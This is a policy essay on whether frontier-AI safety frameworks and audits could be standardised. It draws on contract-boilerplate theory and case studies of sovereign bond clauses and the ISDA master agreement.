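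The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are supposed to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet all of its deadlines before an auditor had found anything.

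The minimum standards may not be the same for every company either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as calling them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own. One company might require an alert within a minute when a model connects to an outside system, while another might require a monthly review of its logs, and both would have a minimum standard by the end of January. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, so the internal standards could be a first step.

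Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds the same weakness in the audits, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry them out, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and a firm that had helped design a company's controls could apparently audit them too. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

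### What an auditor can check against

An audit compares what a company does with a criterion, and the choice of criterion can completely change the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the auditing research organisation AVERI, calls for auditors to verify companies' safety claims and to judge their practices against the companies' own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

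Suppose an auditor finds that a company spent ten hours trying to break its safeguards against biological misuse before releasing a model. If the company promised "appropriate testing" in its policy, the auditor can hardly show that it broke that promise. The company would also pass under SB 53, which requires it to describe its approach to mitigations but sets no minimum number of hours. If an industry standard required 1,000 hours and a written account of every successful attack, the company would clearly fail.

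Without such a standard, an auditor could still report useful findings, such as that the company's claims were true or that its tests seemed inadequate. But the company could dismiss criticism of its tests as one expert's opinion, and another auditor might disagree. Customers also couldn't tell whether a clean report meant that the company did well or that its policy was easy to follow.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set evaluation criteria, not merely confirm that a company used the tests it had chosen for itself. They also want to protect those criteria from gaming. These aims make audits somewhat harder to compare. Readers can't compare two audits that use different criteria, but if companies know exactly what the common criteria are, they can prepare for those and neglect the rest. A standard could fix the questions and the minimum evidence while leaving auditors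 free to choose some of the tests.

The depth of an audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors getting more access and relying less on the company's word at each higher level. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The White House accord has no equivalent scale, so readers who know that a company has hired an auditor still know very little about how much that auditor will see.

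A template seems more promising for the audit report than for the safety framework. Brundage and colleagues want all reports to have the same structure, covering the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Conclusions would expire when a model or its surroundings change too much. Companies could adopt all of this without agreeing on a threshold for biological weapons, and customers could see when two favourable reports had covered different things. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could otherwise turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they call for a body to oversee the auditors.

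The companies may end up writing some of the missing criteria. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to press reports described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

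The planned body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine its members and expel them from the industry, and it is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The plans for the AI body so far include no government oversight, and the reports don't describe any enforcement powers. Without such powers, a company that disliked a standard could leave or never join. Three of the companies due for auditing would also write the auditors' criteria. Their knowledge of the technology is a good reason to involve them, but they would have an interest in setting standards they already meet.

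A government body without regulatory powers could also supply criteria. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes the practices the institute thinks companies need most urgently and how it will work with industry to develop them. Such voluntary guidance could have some legal effect, because SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company that ignored well-known guidance would have to publish a document that left it out, though the company could still comply with the law.

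Older standards offer another starting point. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks name specific dangers and tests, but often don't define risk, give the reason for choosing a threshold, or explain how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards have a mature vocabulary for these things, but they are abstract and were not written for frontier AI. They also change slowly, since the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years. An auditor could use them now to check whether a company had justified its threshold, but would need something more specific to judge whether the threshold was low enough.

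### Flexible minimums or a government hazard scale

Anthropic has argued for a federal law with a minimum set of flexible standards. The law would require the largest developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance or punish employees who raised concerns. The proposal doesn't prescribe technical methods, because Anthropic doesn't want a law "to lock in specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time". Requirements would adapt as companies and experts agreed on better practices.

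The strongest evidence for this position is how quickly thresholds have changed. If a law had mandated METR's eight-hour threshold for automated research or Anthropic's quick biology tests, companies might have spent years meeting a requirement that gave little information about the danger. A minimum disclosure requirement can stay in place while the tests change.

But a common minimum can leave out important safeguards. CSIS found that Anthropic's proposal was the only one of the nine texts without security measures, even though the theft of model weights is one of the oldest concerns in the field. CSIS also found that the same companies, academics and advocacy groups helped shape most of the nine, and judged that the texts' shared contents were the minimum everyone involved could accept. Anthropic similarly describes SB 53 as formalising what responsible companies already did. Such a law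 can stop leading companies from dropping these practices and make others adopt them, at least on paper, but it is less suited to requiring a safeguard that no company has yet chosen to adopt.

A government hazard scale would standardise the substance of company documents as well as their layout. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, proposes such a scale, with set safeguards for each level. Under such a scheme, a public body rather than the company decides how dangerous a model must be to reach a given level and what safeguards it then needs. The company's document could be quite short, stating the model's level, the tests behind that judgement and how the company had put the required safeguards in place.

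A scale would remove much of the reward for vague drafting, since a company could no longer lower its obligations by softening its own text. Auditors could apply the same criterion to every company. A scale would also address the competitive problem that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both raised, because a careful developer wouldn't have to adopt costly safeguards while its rivals did without them. This would hold only for companies the government can regulate, so a US scale would do little about a developer in China.

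Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are the closest thing to a trial of such a scale, and the company gave up much of that system in 2026. A binding scale could solve one of the problems Anthropic met, which was that competitors had not accepted the same limits. But ambiguous test results would still be a problem, whoever set the thresholds. A government would also have to decide what to do when no developer could meet the safeguards for the next level. If it enforced the scale, development would stop, and companies would press hard to have their models placed one level lower.

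The method of measurement matters as much as the levels, because scores depend heavily on how testers count a model's answers. A scale would therefore have to specify the tests, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Someone other than the developer would probably have to run at least some of those tests. The US government has some of the capacity to do this, since by mid-2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

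Americans for Responsible Innovation wants standards that bind companies, but like Anthropic, it worries that Congress could pass a rule that technology then makes outdated. It would give an agency the power to change which companies a law covers and what their frameworks must contain, and to set standards based on industry practice. The two still disagree about who should decide when a practice is good enough to require. Anthropic would wait for consensus, which gives companies that dislike a safeguard a reason to keep disagreeing about it. An agency could act sooner, but it would sometimes have to choose a threshold while experts were still arguing about the tests.

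## Theories of why standard texts spread and persist

If a government agency or industry body published a standard safety framework, companies would still have to adopt it, and someone would eventually have to replace it. Lawyers and economists have studied adoption and replacement in commercial contracts, where drafters copy much of the wording, known as boilerplate, from deal to deal with little or no negotiation. These researchers mostly assume that people copy a text because it is useful to them. Sociologists have argued that organisations adopt the same documents even when the documents don't help them do their work.

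### What a firm gains from copying

Kahan and Klausner (1996) argue in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* that a contract term can become attractive just because other firms use it. They think the simplest explanation of boilerplate, that it is the best wording available, is only part of the answer, because some standard terms in bonds and other securities seem to work badly.

Standard texts are attractive partly because they have been used before. A firm that copies a familiar clause gets wording that other drafters have checked for mistakes, that courts may have interpreted and that investors know how to value. Kahan and Klausner call these gains learning benefits, which pass only from earlier users to later ones. Network benefits come from other users' adoption of the same text, now and in the future. While a clause stays in use, lawyers remember how it works, analysts keep pricing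 it, and courts decide how it applies to new situations. A clause that everyone used twenty years ago and nobody uses today would still have learning benefits but hardly any network benefits.

Firms can therefore end up with poor wording in several ways. A clause may outlive the conditions it suited, or may have been poor from the start. It may also suit most firms but not a minority, who use it anyway because it is common. The market may not correct this, because a firm that writes a better clause takes the risk while later users get much of the benefit. Goetz and Scott (1985) point out in *The Limits of Expanded Choice* that copyright doesn't help much either, because a competitor can express the same idea in other words.

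### Twelve companies and one standard

A small model shows how these incentives could work among AI companies. Each of twelve companies can write a bespoke framework, worth 6 to it, or adopt a standard text, worth 3 + 0.5n if n other companies use the same text. Later, someone writes a better standard, worth 5 + 0.5n, where n is the number of other companies using the new text.

| Other companies using the same text | Bespoke framework | Standard | Better standard |
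|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 11 | 6 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

No company adopts the standard alone, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. Seven companies moving together would break even, and an eighth would bring each of them to 6.5. If all twelve moved, each would get 8.5, and their combined total would rise from 72 to 102. They could all stay with bespoke frameworks even though each would prefer that everyone use the common text.

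If a summit deadline brings all twelve companies onto the first standard before anyone writes the better one, a company that switches alone falls from 8.5 to 5. Because no company gains by switching alone, the old standard persists even after a better one exists, which is called lock-in. Once four companies have moved, a fifth gains by following them, since it gets 7 on the new standard and 6.5 on the old. But the first company to move doesn't get back to 8.5 until eight have moved in total. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, describe the same problem with technical standards, where early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden of a gradual change. Latecomers can also lose, because after seven companies have left the old standard, the remaining five get 5 each, less than a bespoke framework would give them.

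A mediocre standard published early could make it harder for a better one to spread. Four companies with bespoke frameworks could launch the better standard and all be better off, but once every company uses the first standard, nine have to switch together to be better off.

However, lock-in depends on what the companies know about each other. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner showed that an industry doesn't get locked in if its firms have identical preferences and complete information, but it can if information is incomplete. If the twelve companies decided in turn and knew each other's payoffs, the first could switch, confident that the rest would follow. AI companies are fairly well placed to learn this about each other, because there are few of them and the six that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly about common standards.

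Someone may also organise the move to a new standard. Goetz and Scott compare an outdated contract term to a declining shopping district. Each shop stays because the others attract its customers, until a developer buys land elsewhere, persuades enough shops to relocate and profits from the rents. Nobody can own a contract term the way a developer owns land, so fewer people have a reason to organise a change, though trade associations and law firms sometimes organise one. Kahan and Klausner (1997) found in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* that underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, significantly influenced firms' choice of bond terms. METR or the Frontier Model Forum could play a similar role for safety frameworks.

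The model also treats every user as equally valuable to the others, but *Homogeneity Effects in Corporate Law* (2015) argues that firms benefit more from sharing a legal regime with firms like themselves. Stelling and colleagues class five of the twelve real companies as leading in capability. If companies gained only from others in their own group, those five would get at most 5 each from the first standard and would keep their bespoke frameworks. The other seven would get 6 and have no reason to change. This supports METR's choice to write separate drafts for frontier developers and for those behind them, although splitting the users makes each template harder to launch.

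### Why a drafter may prefer the usual wording

The theories so far assume that each company chooses what is best for itself, but the person who drafts the document may have other interests. A lawyer who writes a special clause takes the blame if it fails, whereas a lawyer whose standard clause fails can point out that everyone else used it. A special clause that works earns less credit, because once a problem has arisen it seems obvious that the contract should have covered it. Kahan and Klausner conclude that a lawyer may choose the standard clause even when a tailored one would probably serve the client better. They draw on economic models in which managers copy one another to protect their reputations. In one of these models, only managers with very good or very bad reputations act differently from the rest.

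The same motive could affect safety frameworks. If a model caused a disaster, a company would find it easier to defend having used the industry's usual threshold than having set its own, even a stricter one. A template would make this defence available to more companies.

Habit may also help standard terms persist. Kahan and Klausner describe an experiment in which some people received a lottery ticket and others received three dollars, and everyone could then swap. 82% of those given a ticket kept it, but only 38% of those given cash swapped it for a ticket. Kahan and Klausner suggest that drafters treat the standard term as something they already have and are reluctant to give up.

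Suggested figures can also influence people who are free to ignore them. In another study that Kahan and Klausner describe, students estimated the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Students who were simply asked for an estimate put it at 19.1%. Those first asked whether the chance was above or below 1% put it at 10.8%, and those first asked the same question about 90% put it at 25.7%. A company filling in METR's pre-frontier draft might likewise settle on a number near the printed reference scores without working out what score would be dangerous. Kahan and Klausner present these effects as possible explanations that need testing, and make no claim about their size.

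Good legal advice doesn't seem to be enough to stop poor standard terms from persisting. According to *The Strategy of Boilerplate*, even sophisticated parties with able lawyers keep standard terms that appear worse for them than tailored ones. Companies do revise their standard terms, but unevenly. *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, tracked changes over seven years and found that sellers were more likely to revise terms that let them learn from experience. AI companies test models often but rarely reach the point where they might have to halt development, so they will probably improve their testing clauses faster than their halting clauses.

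### How repeated wording loses its meaning

Repeated use improves a text at first because it exposes mistakes. In the 1970s, many American car insurance policies excluded expensive add-ons such as stereos but didn't mention CB radios. When the radios became popular, insurers had to pay for stolen ones until they could correct the wording at the next renewal. Goetz and Scott compare standard terms to medicines that a regulator has tested more thoroughly than any one patient could.

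Repeating a phrase too often can destroy its meaning. A seal once let people make a binding promise that the law would not otherwise enforce. Drafters then began to write "signed and sealed" on contracts that were already binding, since the words did those contracts no harm, and the phrase became meaningless. The few people who needed a seal to make their promise binding could no longer use the phrase to say so. Goetz and Scott call this rote use. They also describe encrustation, in which layers of legal jargon build up until the text is hard to understand.

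If a template included the promise "we will pause development", companies that never expected to build a dangerous model could copy it without giving anything up. A company that meant it would then need to add details to show this, such as who can order the pause, what work stops and what evidence would end it. If the template required those details from the start, the promise would be harder to copy without thinking.

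Copied wording can also be stricter than a company's conduct. In a 1983 letter to a computer magazine, the head of a software firm explained that it used restrictive licence terms similar to those of Digital Research, a larger company, because Digital Research had won lawsuits against pirates and had not been "sued out of business". The letter added that most software firms were willing to be less restrictive in practice. The licence wording therefore reflected Digital Research's legal history more than how the seller would behave. A safety framework copied for legal protection might likewise reveal little about a company's conduct, even if nobody intended to mislead.

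### Text that readers can take in parts

Smith (2006), in *Modularity in Contracts*, views boilerplate more favourably because it saves readers effort. Smith compares contracts to computer programs made of modules, which are parts with so few connections to the rest that someone can read, replace or reuse one without reworking the others. A clause that names the state whose law applies is one example, because a lawyer can usually change it without changing the price or the delivery date.

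Smith checked a sample of clauses that keep the rest of a contract in force if a court strikes out one part. In 147 of 156 contracts, the clause covered the whole agreement. Lawyers could have specified which parts were essential, as advice books encourage, but readers would then have to work out how each part depended on the others. Writing the extra sentence would take little effort, so Smith concludes that the effort required of readers keeps these clauses simple.

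Because of this simplicity, a portable text conveys something to more people, but less than a tailored text can convey to those who know the background. Authors tend to underestimate the trouble they cause for distant readers because they don't experience it themselves. Property law goes furthest in protecting such readers. Strangers have to respect property rights they never agreed to, so the law allows only a short, fixed list of types. A menu of safety policies would apply the same idea to frameworks and spare readers much of the work that Stelling and colleagues had to do.

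Some parts of a safety framework are easier to standardize than others. A company could add a standard change log or a standard format for test results without altering anything else. A standard capability threshold is much harder to add on its own, because the threshold determines which tests the company needs and how strong its safeguards must be. Adding one without adjusting the rest of the framework can cause errors like the mismatched security level in METR's November draft.

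Kastner (2022), in *Systemic Risk of Contract*, warns that modular drafting has its own risks. A clause that is clear by itself may become uncertain beside another clause, and dividing a document into parts can hide the connections between them. For example, METR's safeguards for harmful manipulation depend on a tier that was left blank. Kastner also describes "modular drift", in which drafters move a clause into a setting where it works differently. A promise to hire an "independent auditor" means much less in the White House accord than in an industry with rules about independence. Anyone who assembles a template from other documents should therefore work through what the whole text would require in a few realistic cases.

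### Documents adopted for appearance

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argues that organisations in the same field become alike even when this doesn't make them more effective. It gives three reasons: governments and powerful partners demand certain practices, organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful, and professionals with similar training bring the same ideas to different employers. Organisations may first adopt a practice to solve a problem, but later adopters may mainly want to look legitimate.

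On this account, a template would spread quickly once a regulator required it or a leading AI company adopted it, and its spread would not be evidence that it worked. Researchers who don't yet know how to measure catastrophic risk have good reason to imitate each other, and advisers such as METR and SaferAI carry ideas between companies. The rush to publish before the Paris summit also fits this account, as a response to government pressure.

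In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that an organisation gains support by adopting the policies and procedures that outsiders expect, but that following them closely may interfere with its work. After adoption, it can keep the support and protect the work by separating policy from practice, which they called decoupling. The policy stays on paper, staff carry on as before, and people avoid inspecting the work too closely. Applied to templates, the theory implies that companies will readily accept new headings but resist outside inspection, and that their conduct will depart furthest from the text where compliance is expensive.

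In the frameworks that SaferAI scored, no company promised outside evaluators the freedom to publish. Meyer and Rowan would expect this, although a company might also withhold that promise to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous information private. OpenAI's pause over Astra is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, because the company interrupted valuable work over a written threshold. Studies of industry codes test the theory better because they compare what companies signed with what they did.

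In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditors often can't judge the quality of work directly, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing the records auditors need, and the audit can reassure the public without establishing whether the work is any good. Anthropic's yearly review has this limitation by design, because it covers procedural compliance.

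Power also worried that auditing could make the work worse. If a template had a blank for hours spent attacking a model's safeguards, a company might actually increase those hours while neglecting a slower investigation for which the template had no blank. Its records would match its conduct, so an auditor looking for decoupling would find nothing wrong. A template with blanks for what the testers found, and what the company changed as a result, would give staff less reason to spend time on unproductive tests.

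### What carries over to AI

Parties to a commercial contract can negotiate it, or at least refuse to sign it. A safety framework is a unilateral promise, and the people it protects have no part in writing it. No market prices its clauses, and few courts have interpreted one. These differences weaken some of the theories and strengthen others.

The weakest prediction is probably that companies will converge on a common text for their own benefit. In the twelve-company model, each additional user was worth 0.5 to every other company. For bonds, much of this kind of benefit comes from investors and courts. With a safety framework, most of it would probably go to regulators, researchers and customers who want to compare companies. If a company kept only 0.1 and readers got the other 0.4, the first standard would be worth 4.1 to each company even if all twelve used it. Companies would prefer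 their bespoke frameworks, worth 6 each, even though the standard would be worth 8.5 per company with the benefit to readers included.

Meetings between companies would not solve this problem, because no company would want to switch to the standard. A regulator would have to require it, or large customers would have to reward companies for using it. The company's share could be higher than 0.1 if a common text made audits cheaper or satisfied several governments at once, so a template's sponsors should probably work on those advantages first.

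Lock-in would also be weaker. If a law required all twelve companies to use a published standard but let them choose which, a company getting 4.1 from the first standard could switch alone to the better one and get 5 immediately. Each switch would make the companies' documents somewhat harder to compare, so the likelier problem would be companies using different standards. An outdated template could still persist if a law named it, auditors assessed companies against it, or drafters kept using it out of habit. Legislators could reduce the first risk by setting a date to review the text.

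Learning benefits apply only partly to AI safety commitments. Goetz and Scott discuss a case in which a buyer and a seller disagreed about whether "chicken" included old stewing birds, in a contract for several hundred thousand pounds of it. The buyer couldn't prove the narrower meaning, and later traders could learn from the ruling. AI companies have no comparable body of rulings on what counts as "meaningful" help with a weapon, though enforcement of California's law may eventually produce some. Until then, the nearest substitutes are published reviews, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Other companies can't learn from an audit that stays confidential.

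The theory of lost meaning applies at least as strongly to safety frameworks as to contracts. Commercial law protects the meaning of some standard phrases, so a seller who writes "as is" leaves the buyer with the whole risk of poor quality. But nobody has the authority to make "safety case" keep a definite meaning across companies' voluntary policies. A template could include a glossary, but someone would still have to object when companies used its terms loosely.

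Smith's argument about distant readers is also stronger for safety frameworks. Someone negotiating a contract can refuse to sign a text that is too hard to follow, which gives the drafter a reason to keep it simple, but the public can't refuse a safety framework. The argument supports fixed forms for provisions such as halting rules, where readers need to know who decides and what stops. It supports fixed thresholds less strongly because, while lawyers know what a standard form like a lease does, researchers still disagree about which test results show that a model is dangerous.

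The sociologists' theories need the least adjustment because they do not depend on a bargain. However, they apply just as well to bespoke frameworks, because a company can ignore a policy it wrote itself. Writing a bespoke framework takes time and expertise, so having one is weak evidence that a company has taken the subject seriously. If a company can fill in a template in an afternoon, the resulting policy does not provide even that evidence. A template could restore some of it by requiring information that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as the results of the latest safety drill and the problems it exposed.

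## Case studies of standard contracts

The pari passu clause in government bonds is the best-studied example of a standard clause whose users had lost track of its meaning. A country's lawyers usually include the clause (Latin for "in equal step") when the country borrows from foreign investors. It promises that the bonds will rank equally with the country's other debts. In a company's bankruptcy, equal ranking helps decide how creditors share what is left. No court can liquidate a country, so it was unclear what the promise required a government to do.

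Suppose a country owes 100 creditors $1 million each and offers each of them new bonds worth $300,000 in exchange. Ninety accept, and ten hold out for full payment. Most lawyers thought the clause only stopped the country from passing a law that ranked the ten below other creditors, which gave them little help. Holdouts argued that it also stopped the country from making its next payment to the ninety unless it paid the ten what it owed them, up to $10 million.

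### A ruling about one version of a clause

A Brussels court accepted the holdouts' reading in a case against Peru in 2000, and Peru quickly settled. In December 2011, a federal court in New York accepted it too in NML v. Argentina, although the US, French, Brazilian and Mexican governments argued against that reading during the litigation. As Gelpern recounts in *The importance of being standard*, court orders then stopped Argentina from making payments on $29 billion of restructured debt.

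The New York courts relied heavily on the exact wording. Argentina had promised equal ranking for its "payment obligations", while many other countries had made the promise without mentioning payment. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, used the ruling to test whether anyone had chosen such differences on purpose. They sorted the clauses into four versions and rated how much each would help holdouts if a court read it literally.

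| Version | What the country promises | Help to holdouts before and after the ruling | Share of offerings in 2011 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank equally | Equal rank with other debts | Low, low | 22.6% | 17.6% | 69.4% |
| Rank equally in payment | Equal rank "in right of payment" | Medium, high | 30.2% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Pay equally | Proportionate payment of creditors | High, high | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
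| Mandatory law | Any of the above, except where mandatory law says otherwise | Lowest, lowest | 47.2% | 47.3% | 21.5% |

The sample covers 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between June 2011 and December 2016. All were under foreign law, because a government can rewrite its own law. Choi and colleagues compared each government's clause with the one it had used before June 2011. They looked for major changes, which altered the core wording, and evidentiary changes, which added a statement about the clause, such as a warning to investors that a court might misread it.

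If the differences between clauses were deliberate, countries with the "in payment" wording had wanted a medium level of risk, and the ruling had given them a high one. We would expect those countries to have added words to restore the medium level, and the others to have left their clauses alone. If the differences came from careless copying, we would expect countries to have been willing to drop them all and agree on one version.

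Few governments changed their contracts at first. The "in payment" wording was slightly more common in 2013 than in 2011, and only four governments had changed their core wording by the end of September 2014. More governments made evidentiary changes, especially those that had recently defaulted and those whose law firms handled many bond issues.

Three meetings in October 2014 brought together the leading lawyers, government debt managers and officials. Two of the study's three researchers had organised one of the meetings, at Columbia Law School, to find out why the clauses hadn't changed. They acknowledge that the meeting may have helped to change them. Two years later, more than two-thirds of new offerings used the plain "rank equally" version of the clause.

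The best evidence for copying error is that countries moved to this version from both directions. Twelve governments removed the exception for mandatory law, which on a literal reading exposed them to more risk from holdouts. If they had chosen the exception for protection, they would be unlikely to have removed it just after holdouts had won. Differences in which debts the clauses covered also began to disappear.

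Governments may have revised the clause under pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had recommended the change and tracked which governments made it. Choi and colleagues reply that the IMF wanted less risk from holdouts, so its pressure doesn't explain why twelve governments accepted more risk. Of 24 governments that made major changes in the later period, 22 also took protective steps that the IMF hadn't asked for.

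Their reply leaves another explanation open. A government might have chosen its wording deliberately and later dropped it because investors had come to prefer the standard version. The earlier difference would then have mattered, but less than the benefit of matching everyone else. More than a fifth of offerings in 2016 also still had the exception for mandatory law. Careless copying explains the data better than deliberate choice does, but the convergence alone can't prove it.

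### Why drafters waited

Interviews with the people who wrote the contracts support the copying explanation. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (Gulati and Scott, 2013) found that over 90% of contracts written after a court's surprising interpretation of the clause contained no attempt to clarify it. According to a Jotwell review of the book, most practitioners could not give a coherent account of the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* (Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati) found that lawyers often explained such terms with stories about where they came from.

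People in the market gave Choi and colleagues four reasons for the delay:

- the first country to change its wording couldn't know how investors would react;
- a higher court might still correct the mistake;
- a new clause might suggest that the old wording, still in force in earlier bonds, really did mean what the court had said;
- the officials and bankers arranging a bond would probably have moved on before any default.

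Some data support the third reason. Up to September 2014, 32.9% of governments that had issued bonds in the previous few years used the risky "in payment" wording, compared with 13.5% of those that had not. The newcomers had few or no old bonds to worry about. But they were also a different group of countries, including Mongolia, Ethiopia and Rwanda, so their lawyers may have started from other templates.

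AI companies don't have decades of old frameworks still in force, so a bad clause should be easier to replace. But clarifying a promise could still embarrass a company. If it added that "pause" includes training as well as release, a regulator might ask whether it had kept training during an earlier pause. The fourth reason applies more directly, since the person who writes a halting rule may have left the company by the time a model triggers it.

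Gulati and Scott put much of the blame on large law firms, whose need to process many deals created conflicts of interest that the lawyers often didn't notice. AI companies write few safety frameworks, so this pressure should be weaker there. It could return if outside advisers began supplying the same template to dozens of developers.

Drafters can also keep a clause that everyone understands but that works badly. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* cites a survey by Kahan and Klausner of event risk covenants, which protect a company's bondholders if, for example, a takeover leaves the company with much more debt. The standard remedy lets investors sell their bonds back at face value, say $100. If a takeover cuts a bond's price from $110 to $103, this right is useless. If rising interest rates had already cut the price to $90, and the takeover cuts it to $85, the same right gives the investor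 $10 more than the bond was worth before the takeover. Kahan and Klausner considered both this remedy and the standard trigger, based on a fall in the company's credit rating, inferior to available alternatives.

### A standard that did change

Lawyers in the same market replaced another poor clause much faster. Government bonds issued under New York law used to require every holder's consent before a country could change the payment terms, so a single investor could block the change. The replacement, a collective action clause, lets a large majority of holders, such as 75%, bind the rest.

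*Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts* (Gulati and Choi, 2004) traces the change through bond offerings from 1995 to early 2004. It began when debtors unexpectedly started to use exit consents. Investors who accepted an exchange voted, before giving up their old bonds, to remove other protections from them, which made the old bonds less attractive to keep. The unanimity requirement therefore protected investors less than they had thought. Drafters did little at first, but then switched in large numbers, led by law firms that handled many government bonds.

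Choi and colleagues date the reform of the voting rules from late 2001 to mid-2003. That reform required pages of new text. Changing the pari passu clause required only a few lines, but widespread change came some fifteen years after the Brussels ruling. Choi and colleagues suggest that people could agree on new voting rules because everybody understood the old ones. They admit that the comparison is imperfect because the two clauses serve different purposes.

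The new voting rules did not solve the problem. An investor who bought just over a quarter of a bond issue could still block a deal, and Greece and Ukraine later faced holdouts with blocking positions. Gelpern and Gulati's *Public Symbol in Private Contract* draws on more than 100 interviews with investors, lawyers, economists and officials. Officials had publicly called the reform a triumph of market forces, but in private few interviewees thought the change in substance was effective. Similarly, if AI companies quickly adopted a new standard halting clause, that would be weak evidence that the clause would work.

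### A fixed text with a separate list of departures

When a lawyer copies and edits a whole bond contract, changes can be hard to find because they could be on any page. They are easier to find in the standard contract for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate or a share price. Most derivatives traders use this standard contract, the Master Agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which began in the 1980s as a group of dealers. Gelpern puts the amounts referenced in these trades at close to $500 trillion.

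The contract has several parts:

- the master agreement, a printed form to which the parties add only their names;
- the schedule, where they choose between options and write any additions or amendments;
- booklets of definitions for each kind of trade;
- a short confirmation of each trade, with little more than dates, amounts and rates.

Anyone who knows the printed form can go straight to the schedule, where, according to ISDA, parties choose "whether and how certain provisions" will apply. In *Keeping to ISDA's schedule*, Walker and Usher warn companies against automatically accepting the document as a standard form. A uniform core therefore confines most of the negotiation to one place but doesn't remove it.

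Departing from the core can also be costly. The agreement allows netting, so two firms that owe each other $100 million and $90 million can settle just the $10 million difference. Banks need legal opinions that netting would survive a bankruptcy before they can hold less capital against these trades. GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple* predicted that the opinions for the 2002 edition would probably assume no material amendments to the printed form. A firm that rewrote the form might therefore have to pay for its own opinion.

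A safety framework could use the same design. An industry body would publish numbered clauses, and each company would publish only a schedule with its thresholds, its choices and every departure from the common text. The entry for a halting clause might read, "Accepted, except that the board decides instead of the chief executive." Readers could then compare twelve short schedules instead of working through more than 100 pages of frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did. If a company weakened a promise without announcing it, readers could spot the change much more easily in a schedule of a few pages.

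### How new editions spread

ISDA revises its texts, but users don't always adopt the new editions. Most of the market took about two years to make the 1992 edition its first choice for new trading partners. The 2002 edition spread more slowly, even though ISDA obtained 41 legal opinions on it and held seminars around the world. About 18 months after publication, GlobalCapital's *ISDA's Ugly Duckling* described usage as patchy and the general attitude as "after you", with even large banks often waiting for someone else to ask for the edition. About 100 of ISDA's 600 members had taken part in drafting it. *ISDA's Ugly Duckling*, written by a consultant on these contracts, still predicted that the edition would become dominant within two years.

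ISDA uses protocols to amend contracts already in force. It posts a set of amendments on its website, and each firm that wants them signs up. The amendments then apply between any two firms that have signed up, so they don't have to negotiate with each other. ISDA also keeps a public list of the firms that have signed up.

Some protocols have attracted far more firms than others. GlobalCapital counted 1,132 firms for a 1998 protocol on the arrival of the euro, but only 287 for one that updated older documents to fit the 2002 edition. By January 2021, more than 12,000 parties had joined a protocol that prepared contracts for the end of Libor and similar interest rates, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective*. The market had grown by then, but the two popular protocols also dealt with events that would disrupt contracts whether or not firms were ready,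 while firms could stay with the 1992 edition without such disruption. The rush of safety frameworks before the Paris summit fits the same pattern.

ISDA (2025) has since opened a protocol under which firms' share-based derivatives automatically use the definitions current on the trade date, with effect from 26 October 2026. A safety template could similarly apply the version in force when a company starts training a model. The company couldn't choose an older, easier version, and the rules wouldn't change halfway through a project. But a company might be bound by a clause it had never read, so the body in charge of the template would have to give notice of each revision and let companies record objections in their schedules.

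### One text, one mistake

Gelpern recommends that government bonds use something like ISDA's design. A central body would write the core terms, consult the public and meet perhaps twice a year to consider revisions. Countries would refer to the core text and put their own terms in separate schedules, so a court could assume that any departure was intentional.

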